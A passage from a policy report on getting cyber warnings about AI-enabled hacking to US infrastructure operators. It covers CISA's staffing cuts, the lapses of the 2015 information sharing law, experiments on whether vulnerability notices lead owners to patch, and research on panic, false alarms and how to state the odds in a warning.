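CISA has fewer people to make those calls. More than a thousand people have left the agency during the second Trump administration, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials.

The cuts also damaged CISA's relationships with companies. An industry source said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* that companies found it harder to know whom to contact at CISA when they had information to share. A power company that has lost its contact at the agency may not report odd activity that would have helped CISA warn others.

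Some experts doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure well even before the cuts, so more staff would not necessarily improve its warnings. Andersen, by then acting director, said in June that the agency was ready to carry out the order. He had also told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people, but the White House's 2027 budget proposed cutting as many as 766 jobs at the agency.

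In September Andersen said that CISA would look for people with broad knowledge of infrastructure instead of advisers for particular sectors. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he said (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This is a reasonable way to spread a small staff over 16 sectors, but a generalist may not know that a water plant can't simply restart its pumps, and an operator who gets impractical advice once may ignore the next call.

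CISA also appears to have no part in the White House's newest AI project, a task force that Trump announced on October 4 and called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Around the same time, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

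A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could have trouble working with operators without the agency. CISA may be involved in private, but a utility that has dealt with it for years can't tell from the announcements whether to call CISA, the Treasury or the task force now.

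### A lost forum and lost funding

Warnings also became harder to deliver in 2025, when DHS ended the confidential meetings held under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. DHS has since proposed a replacement. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings and open their records. The council was exempt, so officials and rival power companies could discuss a weakness together without making it public. Officials can still talk to one company at a time, but that takes longer, and the companies don't hear one another's questions.

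The other change affected local governments, which run many water systems, public hospitals and emergency call centers. For years they could join their own body, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, for free because the federal government paid much of the cost. CISA ended its funding on September 30, 2025, and the center began charging membership fees. A large city can probably afford the fees, but a small town may decide that it can't, and it is also less likely to have anyone who reads federal advisories.

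### The 2015 information sharing law

Companies also need to know that passing on a warning won't get them into legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another. It also lets competitors share this information without breaking antitrust law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, the act keeps companies from losing legal privilege over what they share.

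Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. It first lapsed when the government shut down on October 1, 2025, and Congress restored it until the end of January. On February 3, 2026, Trump signed a renewal through September 30 that also covered the earlier gaps, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap spending bill then extended the law to December 11.

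On December 8, three days before the law was due to expire again, the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the law and fund the government through March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The administration and both parties support a long renewal of the law, which is often called CISA 2015. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked the renewal because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. His complaint is about the past conduct of the agency CISA, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

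In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defense bill, arguing that AI has made fast sharing more important. The House version of the bill includes the renewal but the Senate's doesn't, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The renewal's chances may improve in 2027, when Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to replace Paul as chair.

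The lapses seem to have done less harm than the business groups feared. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's sharing center, said in Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* that the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" either, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Both men run groups whose members already trust one another, so they might not notice companies that stayed out on their lawyers' advice.

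A lapse would affect what the government and the sharing centers learn from companies, including through Gold Eagle, which relies on the law's protections. The government could still issue advisories, as it did long before 2015. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

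### Operators outside every route

A water utility with 2,000 customers shows how an operator can miss every warning. Nobody there has a security clearance. The town left the sharing center when the center began to charge, NERC's alerts are for power companies, and the clerk who handles the utility's email has never heard of CISA. Officials would call only if someone noticed an exposed device and identified its owner. At 100 calls every working day, officials would need more than a year and a half to reach all of the country's roughly 40,000 small water systems.

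Small private clinics and local power distributors can be just as isolated. Contractors and software firms that serve several sectors can be too, because most sharing centers and federal departments each deal with a single sector. A firm that maintains controllers for water plants, food factories and office buildings may not fit clearly into any of them.

The June order identified the right kinds of operator, and some help has followed. Starks reported in the autumn that the national cyber director had launched a pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. The pilot may be a good way to learn what such hospitals need, but it can't get an urgent warning to hospitals in other states.

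Suppliers could reach many of these operators sooner. The contractor who maintains a utility's controllers knows which models the utility has and may be able to log in and fix them the same afternoon. Companies that run accounts for small banks or host patient records for clinics can often repair a flaw for every customer at once. Equipment makers can also help, although many sell through distributors and don't know where a device ended up. Every state also has an office that inspects drinking water systems and has their contact details.

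Suppliers, however, have reasons to stay quiet. A contractor that set up insecure remote access, for example, might prefer not to tell its customers. When a company with a new product to sell does send a warning, the warning looks like an advertisement. It would help if suppliers could forward an official notice that identifies which steps are free and that anyone can check on a government website.

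### Britain's Early Warning service

Britain's NCSC avoids much of the search for owners by asking organisations to register in advance. Its Early Warning service is free and open to British organisations of any size. An organisation enters its internet addresses and domain names. The NCSC compares them with reports from its own sources, security companies and other partners, and notifies the organisation of any match. The organisation may learn that one of its machines is probably infected, that someone is using its network to probe other computers, or that a vulnerable service is open to the internet.

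The NCSC already knows whom to contact at these organisations, so it doesn't need a subpoena. CISA has a similar arrangement with the governments and infrastructure operators that sign up for its free scans. It checks their internet addresses for flaws and regularly sends them the results. Both services produce up-to-date contact lists, which officials could also use for general warnings that aren't tied to particular internet addresses, such as the NCSC's December 1 message about AI.

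Both depend on operators to come forward, though, and those with no security staff are the least likely to know they can. A small plant that connects through a mobile network may also have no fixed IP address to register. Officials could reach more operators by asking each maintenance contractor to enrol all the plants it looks after, since one contractor that agrees might add dozens of operators that would never have signed up themselves.

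## Do operators act on the warnings they receive?

An operator that gets a warning may still do nothing. Researchers have measured how often this happens by scanning the internet for machines with a known flaw, writing to some of the owners and then scanning again. The best experiments delay warning some owners, because many fix their machines unprompted. Most of this research concerns specific flaws, so it is better evidence about warnings of that kind than about warnings of AI capabilities.

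### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers steal a server's secret keys, became public on April 7, 2014, and received worldwide publicity. Most of the best-known websites patched it within a day. But *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of large warning campaigns, reports that 588,686 machines were still vulnerable more than two weeks later.

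A team of American researchers looked up a contact address for each affected network and randomly split the addresses into two groups. They emailed the first group on April 28 and the second on May 7. Just before the second emails went out, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second, so the email had prompted about one contact in eight to start patching sooner. The second group then caught up, and both levelled off at about 57%.

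Because the first recipients were chosen at random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. But the researchers counted a network as responding if it patched at least one machine, and since everyone soon got an email, nobody knows how many would eventually have patched without one. They also left out embedded devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them. Industrial controllers are embedded devices, so the result may not apply to a water plant.

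Seventeen recipients answered a survey. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and had begun repairs. Their most common explanations for the unrepaired machines were that they did not control them or that their own scans had missed them. The list of their vulnerable machines, which a general warning cannot provide, was probably what helped them.

### Emails about exposed industrial equipment

Several of the same researchers then tested what makes a notice work. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) covered three problems, including 45,770 industrial control systems that anyone could reach from the internet. Some were Siemens S7 devices, the family that US agencies warned about in August 2026.

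The researchers randomly assigned contacts to different warning methods or to a control group that received no warning. They emailed some contacts directly, with either a short or a detailed message. For others, they wrote to the national response team of the country concerned or asked US-CERT to pass the information on.

Two days later, 6.8% of the directly emailed contacts had secured at least one industrial system, compared with 1.7% when the notice went to national teams and 1.0% when it went to US-CERT. After two weeks, contacts who had received the detailed email were three times as likely as the control group to have fixed something. The US-CERT group did no better than the control group, and the researchers suspected that the agency had not forwarded the reports.

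Even with the best method, at most 18% of contacts fixed any of their machines, and many of those fixed only some. A month later, the researchers emailed a random half of the contacts who had not acted. The reminder made no measurable difference, so forgetfulness was probably not the main problem.

The addresses came from public records of who runs each network, so some emails went to an internet provider instead of the equipment's owner. All five contacts for equipment using DNP3, a protocol designed for power grids, were providers. None of those systems had become safe within ten days, though five contacts are too few to prove much.

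### Notices that nobody opened

In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues used more than 24,000 web domains to investigate why notices achieve so little. Their 2016 experiment had already shown that delivery was a large part of the problem.

In that experiment, researchers tried four routes to the owners of vulnerable websites: standard email addresses, the address in the site's registration record, the hosting company, and trusted intermediaries such as national response teams. Each message linked to a full report. Recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports. Every message bounced for half the WordPress sites contacted at standard addresses. Ten of the 20 national response teams acknowledged the researchers' email but never opened a report.

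Owners fixed about 40% of the sites whose reports someone had opened. Better delivery might not bring the other sites up to that rate, because people who open a security report are probably more careful than those who don't. The comparison with unwarned sites is more reliable. After a month, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% of the control group, so about nine in ten of those repairs would have happened without a warning, many of them through routine updates.

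These were websites, many of them small, and a power company should be easier to reach. Up to 70.4% of emails to domain owners also failed to arrive in *Make notifications great again*, a separate set of experiments with the owners and operators of internet name servers.

### A test on shipping companies and ports in 2026

The most recent experiment involved infrastructure operators. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, examined 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March, when attacks in the Middle East had raised fears of retaliation against French shipping. They found 88 serious problems, including databases that anyone could reach and a file of passwords and keys. They then sent private reports covering 43 of the organisations' web domains.

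Vallet and Monnier found that by November, 52% of the serious problems they could recheck were gone at organisations that had received a report, compared with 54% at those that had not. They concluded that a single email had made no measurable difference.

The study is too small to show that such emails are useless. It compared 44 problems with 35, so chance alone could move the difference by about 20 percentage points in either direction. It could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one after Heartbleed. The researchers also did not choose recipients at random, and their list of recipients may be incomplete.

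At organisations with no record of a report, 54% of the serious problems disappeared within eight months, although some may only have dropped out of the scanning records. So if a warning programme finds that recipients fixed half of their flaws, they may have fixed as many without the warnings.

### CISA's ransomware warnings

CISA has two programmes that warn organisations about ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. In one, CISA looks for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. Its regional staff then tell the owner the device's make and model, its internet address, how the agency found it and how to fix it, according to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023).

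The latest published results are for 2023, when CISA sent 1,754 of these notices. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner later patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline, according to Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*. There was no control group, so the notices could have caused most of those actions or very few. CISA could find out by delaying a random half of its less urgent notices for a week, as the Heartbleed researchers did.

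The published sector breakdown lists 440 notices to healthcare organisations but only 10 to water utilities. It does not separate rural hospitals from large ones or show which sectors fixed the most, so nobody can use it to judge whether small operators respond.

The other programme warns organisations that intruders are already in their network and preparing to attack. In the programme's first months, CISA notified more than 60 organisations, many of which stopped the attack in time, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts*. The agency sent more than 1,200 notices in 2023, and Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported another 2,131 by November 2024. The latest total, from August 2025, was 4,300.

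CISA estimates that these notices prevented more than $9 billion in damage. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, more cautiously calls this damage "potentially" prevented. The estimate works out to about $2.1 million per notice, while Radesky and colleagues cite an industry average of $1.85 million to recover from one ransomware attack. CISA's estimate also covers disruption and lawsuits, but it still seems to depend on either most notices stopping an attack or a smaller number stopping very expensive ones. The public figures don't include the number of recipients that stopped an attack.

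These notices probably work better than most, because the recipient has an intruder to remove and an obvious reason to hurry. But the programme relied on a single employee, David Stern, to send them. Stern resigned in December 2025 after being told to move to a job at the federal disaster agency or leave, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it feared that the researchers who supplied the tips had trusted Stern personally and might not trust a successor.

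### Why warned operators do not act

The most detailed answers come from Japan. In late 2020 and early 2021, a research team telephoned organisations whose equipment for managing facilities remotely was visible on the internet. It reached the person responsible at 93 operators and asked what each would do about several possible fixes.

The fix that operators resisted most was restricting access to the device, for example with a firewall. Twenty-six said they could not do it and another 14 chose not to. They gave these reasons:

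| Reason for not restricting access | Operators |
|---|---|
| They needed the current setup for their work | 18 |
| Nothing bad had happened so far | 12 |
| No budget | 4 |
| Nobody able to do the work | 4 |
| A manager decided against it | 2 |

A more persuasive warning might have convinced the 12 operators who had seen no harm. It would have done little for the eight who lacked money or skilled staff, or for the 18 who needed remote access, because those 18 needed a safer way to work.

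Some operators depended on a supplier, and three could not update their device's built-in software because they had no contract with the company that had installed it. A supplier that receives a notice may not act on it either. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of web hosting companies, found that many do not closely monitor abuse on their customers' sites or make the customers fix it.

For 56 devices, the people the Japanese callers reached did not know about the equipment, though in some cases the callers may have phoned the wrong organisation. One operator said it had already restricted access to its three devices, but the team's scan had found them open.

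Unclear instructions also cause delay, as they did after the first Aurora notice in 2007. Of the 23 contacts who asked Li and colleagues for more information, 15 had received the short email with no link and three had received the detailed one. Recipients may also suspect that a warning is fraudulent. German and Dutch contacts responded worse to emails in their own language than to English ones, and some recipients found it odd that an American university would send a translation. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) lists mistrust among the problems that earlier campaigns met. CISA lets recipients of its ransomware notices check that the sender is genuine.

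### Warnings that come with help

Telephone calls seem to work much better than emails. When the Japanese team reached the person responsible, 58% of the devices later disappeared from its scans. The figure was 23% when the callers reached only the organisation's main number, and 13% for devices whose operators got no call.

The team did not choose whom to call at random, and an organisation that can find the right engineer is probably better run than one that can't. Some operators had also only removed the facility's name from the login page, which makes a device harder to find but no harder to break into. Still, the gap is large enough that the calls probably helped. The calls also took a lot of work, requiring a team of four, who phoned one operator 21 times.

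Water utilities in the United States are the most encouraging case. In October 2024, the internet-scanning company Censys found nearly 400 control screens for water facilities on the open internet. Anyone with a web browser could operate 40 of them and view another 264. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* explains that the company doubted the utilities would respond to a stranger's message, so it contacted the screens' manufacturer and the EPA instead.

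The manufacturer thanked Censys but did not commit to doing anything. After the EPA contacted it, the manufacturer began helping its customers secure their screens, and the EPA's regional offices worked on the problem too. Within nine days, 24% of the systems the EPA had been told about were secure. About a month after the first contact, 58% were, and by May 2025 fewer than 20 of the 304 open screens were still open.

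This case has no control group either, but routine maintenance alone is unlikely to explain such a rapid fall. All the utilities used the same product, so one company could help them all. A warning that affects 300 utilities with equipment from 50 manufacturers would be much harder to follow up.

| Warning | What recipients got | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Email with a list of machines | 39.5% in eight days | 26.8% |
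| WordPress sites, 2016 | Email with a link to a report | 25.8% in a month | 23.3% |
| French shipping and ports, 2026 | Email with advice | 52% in eight months | 54% |
| Japanese facilities, 2020–21 | Phone call to the person responsible | 58% | 13% |
| CISA ransomware flaws, 2023 | Notice and follow-up from regional staff | 49% | Unknown |
| US water control screens, 2024 | Help from the regulator and manufacturer | 58% in about a month | Unknown |

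The studies count different things, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row. Even so, the evidence favours warnings that come with a person who can help. CISA now offers less of that help. In September 2026 it ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026).

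### Warnings backed by a legal duty

A legal duty gives an operator a reason to act, but the operator also needs staff to do the work. Nuclear plants had engineers to make their Aurora repairs and a regulator that wanted progress reports, and they reported finishing quickly. Federal agencies still miss CISA's mandatory patching deadlines. In France, 89% of the organisations that Vallet and Monnier examined showed at least one possible sign of breaking the EU's NIS2 rules. Rules may have little more effect than an emailed warning if nobody checks compliance.

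Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a harsher method, in which an internet provider cuts off a customer's vulnerable device until the customer fixes it. They thought this might work better than a message alone because recipients often have too little incentive to act. Doing this to a hospital would be dangerous because its doctors may need the connection to treat patients. For a small utility, it would be safer to impose a modest duty, such as reporting within 30 days whether its controllers are on the internet, and provide an engineer who can help disconnect them.

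### What a warning can achieve without a patch

Two of these experiments offer clues about how operators would respond to a capability warning, although none of them tested one. In the 2016 website experiment, 925 sites had flaws with no ready-made patch. The owners of 12.6% of the notified sites fixed them, compared with 2.2% of the control group. Part of that difference came from a single repair to shared code, which protected nine notified sites at once. Even so, some owners were willing to work out their own repair when a notice showed them exactly what was wrong, which a general warning about AI can't do.

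Because an attacker might already have stolen a site's secret key, experts also advised owners to replace the key and the digital certificate that went with it. The Heartbleed researchers found that within a month, 73% of the vulnerable machines had been patched, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites had new certificates. Of those, 14% reused the old key and gained nothing. The researchers suspected that owners skipped the extra work because the theft was uncertain. The harm in a capability warning is usually uncertain too, so operators may respond the same way.

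Asking for cheap, easy steps therefore helps. After the calls in Japan, 29 of the 93 operators changed weak passwords, which needed no budget and did not interrupt their work. Only 11 restricted access to their devices. Both steps protect against attackers who use AI, and operators can take them without knowing which flaw a model will find next.

Officials could measure some of a warning's results by scanning for exposed controllers before and after it goes out. They would have to ask operators about work a scan can't detect, such as practising how to run a water plant by hand.

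## Do warnings cause panic, or stop being heeded?

Warnings can also do harm, because people may panic or may hear so many warnings that they ignore the next one. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in fires, storms and other disasters, where they have found very little panic and mixed evidence that people stop heeding repeated warnings.

### How people behave in disasters

"Panic" can mean strong fear, or headlong flight in which people abandon others to save themselves. Fear is common in disasters, but Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, concluded from decades of research that such flight is very rare. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes Quarantelli as saying that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of it.

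Clarke describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. Staff told about 1,200 people in one room to leave. Most filed calmly towards two side exits, and some began to push or jump over tables only when smoke and flames reached them. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

A Swedish case comes closer to a public warning. A radio station broadcast a fictional news report about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media reported widespread panic. According to Quarantelli, researchers who later surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled. Since most listeners didn't believe the report, the case is weak evidence of how people respond to a danger they believe in, but it is a good reason to distrust early press reports of panic.

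Officials who expect panic may hold back information that people need. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. Clarke reports that the representatives were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Officials and experts who knew that the 2004 tsunami might be coming gave no warning for the same reason, according to a note added in 2005 to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication.

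False reassurance also makes later warnings less credible. Clarke gives the example of the US Army, which said no gas could escape while it destroyed its chemical weapons. Some did escape, and researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Those people might not believe the Army if it told them to evacuate.

People in authority can overreact too. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) considers how leaders may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, with examples including the 2001 anthrax attacks. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive", but it is a useful caution for a company whose chief executive might order the whole network offline after reading a headline.

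### Why a bank run is different

Quarantelli left financial panics out of the review, and they need separate treatment. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that usually have to coincide before people panic: they believe they are about to be trapped, the ways out seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. These conditions rarely occur together in disasters, but they can when a bank is failing.

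Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash and $80 million in sound loans, which would bring in only $60 million if the bank sold them this week. The bank can pay all its depositors if they stay, but if they all try to leave now, it can raise only $80 million, and the last to withdraw will be left $20 million short. A depositor who expects others to leave therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if the rumour that started the run is false. Each withdrawal also weakens the bank, whereas the nightclub's customers did not make the fire worse by leaving.

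Deposit insurance gives most US households little reason to join a bank run, because the government covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A company that keeps its payroll in one account has more reason, since its balance may exceed that limit. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, many of them companies with uninsured deposits.

Losses on the bank's investments set off that run, so it doesn't show how depositors would respond to a cyber warning. A closer example is the ransomware attack of May 2021 that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline to the eastern United States. Drivers bought so much fuel that many stations ran out. Filling up early was sensible for each driver, but together they made the shortage worse. However, they were responding to a real interruption, which a capability warning does not involve.

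A general warning about AI gives depositors less reason to run than a warning about a particular bank. Press accounts of the Treasury's April meeting with bank chiefs mention no rush of withdrawals. Moving money from one bank to another would have made little sense, because the same models threatened both. The risk of a run would have been greater if people had thought that large banks were ready and small ones were not, because they would then have had a reason to move their money to the large banks.

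Investors can move faster than depositors, as they did in December 2026, when warnings about encryption lifted security companies' shares and unsettled cryptocurrency markets. Selling an asset because its protection may have weakened is not necessarily panic. A public warning is most dangerous when it identifies one weak bank. Officials can warn that bank and its supervisor privately, and publish only the advice that applies to every bank.

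### False alarms and tornado deaths

Many forecasters fear the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore real warnings. Researchers can study this effect in US tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms.

The most worrying result is that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

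Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. A forecaster who warns more readily catches more tornadoes but issues more false alarms, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other.

They counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, looked at behaviour more directly. They telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 severe weather events and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. The study's estimate implies that the odds of taking protective action fell by about 18% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

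The households hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. In most areas, more than half of the warnings were false, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey's response rate was only 11%, so the people who answered may not have been typical.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

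Differences in method may partly explain the conflict. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories of a longer period. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm, which may have left too little contrast to detect an effect. The studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but that most people don't stop listening after a few of them.

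Repeated malfunctions may be worse. An evacuation alarm in the town of Carnation went off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said, "I just don't trust it anymore."

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

People can also tire of a warning that never changes. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, from green for low to red for severe. Officials never lowered the national level to green or blue, the two lowest levels, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The level also stayed the same for so long that travellers could learn nothing about a given day's danger from the orange sign in an airport. When the government abandoned the scale in 2011, the level had been orange for aviation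 and yellow for everything else for nearly five years, The Washington Times (2011) reported.

The alerts were not much more useful when the level did change. OODA Loop reported that local officials complained the information was too vague, which left police "scrambling to figure out" what to do. *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (Schneier, 2009) argued that an alert is ineffective if it spreads vague dread without giving people anything to do.

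In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force reported that the public was at best indifferent to the colour-coded system and at worst had disturbingly little confidence in it. Half of the task force's members still wanted to keep the colours as one part of an alert. Janet Napolitano, then the homeland security secretary, said the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics", and she scrapped the colours.

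The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began on April 26, 2011. It had two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and expected very soon. The Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) required each alert to state its level, summarise the threat, and explain what the government was doing and what others should do.

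Each alert also had to have an end date. The Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011) explains that officials would review the protective measures until they decided to change, extend or end the alert. They therefore had to decide to extend an alert, whereas under the old system they could leave the colour unchanged for years. According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, an extension or cancellation went out the same way as the original alert, so the people who had heard the warning could also hear that it was over.

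The two levels did not suit a danger with no known plot or target, so in 2015 the department added a "bulletin" for general threats. The bulletin is the closest equivalent to a warning about AI capabilities.

### An experiment with forecasts that state the odds

If false alarms reduce trust, officials could issue fewer warnings or explain how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compares the two approaches. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

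The participants were 388 students, each playing the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If a manager didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Most of the students got advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level. The researchers gave different groups different levels. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so a manager who always followed the advice would have had these results:

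| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest advice recommended salt on 45 nights, and 29 of those were false alarms. Raising the threshold for recommending salt to 40% avoided 21 of the false alarms, but the nine extra freezes cost more than the salt saved.

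Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing it slightly, by raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30%, made no significant difference to their decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Telling them the chance of freezing improved both. Among students given advice with the 20% threshold, the average expected cost fell from $1,050 a night to $991 when they also saw the chance, nearly halfway to the $920 that perfect use of the advice would have cost.

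Stating the odds sometimes discouraged a worthwhile precaution. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, but students who saw that chance salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They probably thought a one-in-five chance was too low to bother with. A warning about an unlikely but damaging event should therefore state the odds and explain why acting is still worthwhile.

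LeClerc also told some students how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. On ordinary nights, these students made worse decisions than those who saw a plain percentage. Officials should be careful with statements such as "attacks are five times as likely as last year", which can describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

### When acting on a warning pays

The best level in the experiment was 20% because salt cost a fifth of the penalty it prevented. The same rule applies to any precaution. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *p* the chance of that loss if the operator does nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/*L*.

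Suppose a warning leads two factories to consider shutting down for a week, which would cost each $200,000. A chemical plant would avoid a $10 million loss if the attack came, so shutting down saves money on average if the chance of attack is above 200,000/10,000,000, or 2%. A bottling plant would avoid a $1 million loss, so its threshold is 20%.

If the chance of an attack is 5%, the chemical plant should shut down, because spending $200,000 avoids an expected loss of $500,000. The bottling plant should stay open, because shutting down would also cost $200,000 but avoid an expected loss of only $50,000. An order for everyone to shut down would therefore be wrong for the bottling plant. If officials instead give the chance of an attack, each plant can compare it with its own threshold for shutting down.

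The rule also explains why good warnings produce so many false alarms. At a 5% chance, the chemical plant would shut down unnecessarily 19 times out of 20. Over 20 such warnings, it would spend $4 million to avoid, on average, one $10 million loss. Its managers might still stop trusting the warnings after the fifth false alarm, unless someone had told them at the start that most would be false alarms.

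*L* includes only the damage the precaution would prevent. If a shutdown prevented half the damage, the thresholds would double to 4% and 40%. Cheap precautions have much lower thresholds. If the bottling plant could avoid the same $1 million loss by spending $2,000 to change its passwords, doing so would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%.

An operator may also ignore other people's losses when deciding whether to act on a warning. Suppose a failure would cost a water utility $1 million and its customers $9 million, and preventing it would cost $200,000. Prevention is worth the cost to the utility only if the chance of failure is above 20%, although it is worth the cost to the community as a whole at anything above 2%. If the chance is 5%, the utility has no financial reason to act, even if it fully believes the warning. If the government paid $160,000 of the cost, the utility's threshold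 would fall to 4% and it would act.

### What a good warning states

An operator needs enough information to work out its own chance of harm, how long that estimate applies and what each precaution would cost. US tornado warnings already cover much of this, since they include the area, the time and duration, the expected hazard and advice on what to do. The table shows the equivalent information for a warning about AI capabilities, with invented examples.

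| What the warning states | What the operator can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | Judge whether the danger applies to its equipment | An AI model broke into industrial controllers in a test where nobody was defending them |
| How sure the sender is | Estimate its own risk | Criminals will probably have a similar model within six months (60% to 80%) |
| What to do | Compare costs and start with the cheapest steps | Take controllers off the public internet this week, but do not stop production |
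| When it expires | Plan staff time and know when to look again | Extra night-time monitoring ends on March 31 unless officials extend it |

The example gives the chance that criminals will get a capable model, not the chance that they will attack a particular factory. If there is a 70% chance that they get the model, and a factory with exposed controllers would then have a 5% chance of a damaging attack, the factory's overall chance is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%. That is above the chemical plant's 2% threshold and below the bottling plant's 20%. Officials can better estimate the 70%, while the factory knows more about its own exposure.

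Officials will often have only a rough estimate, but a numerical range is still more useful than words alone. The NCSC's December warning used the phrase "possible – perhaps likely", which readers could take to mean anything from 10% to 70%. A wide range also shows operators that the sender is unsure, so they can favour steps that would be worthwhile at either end.

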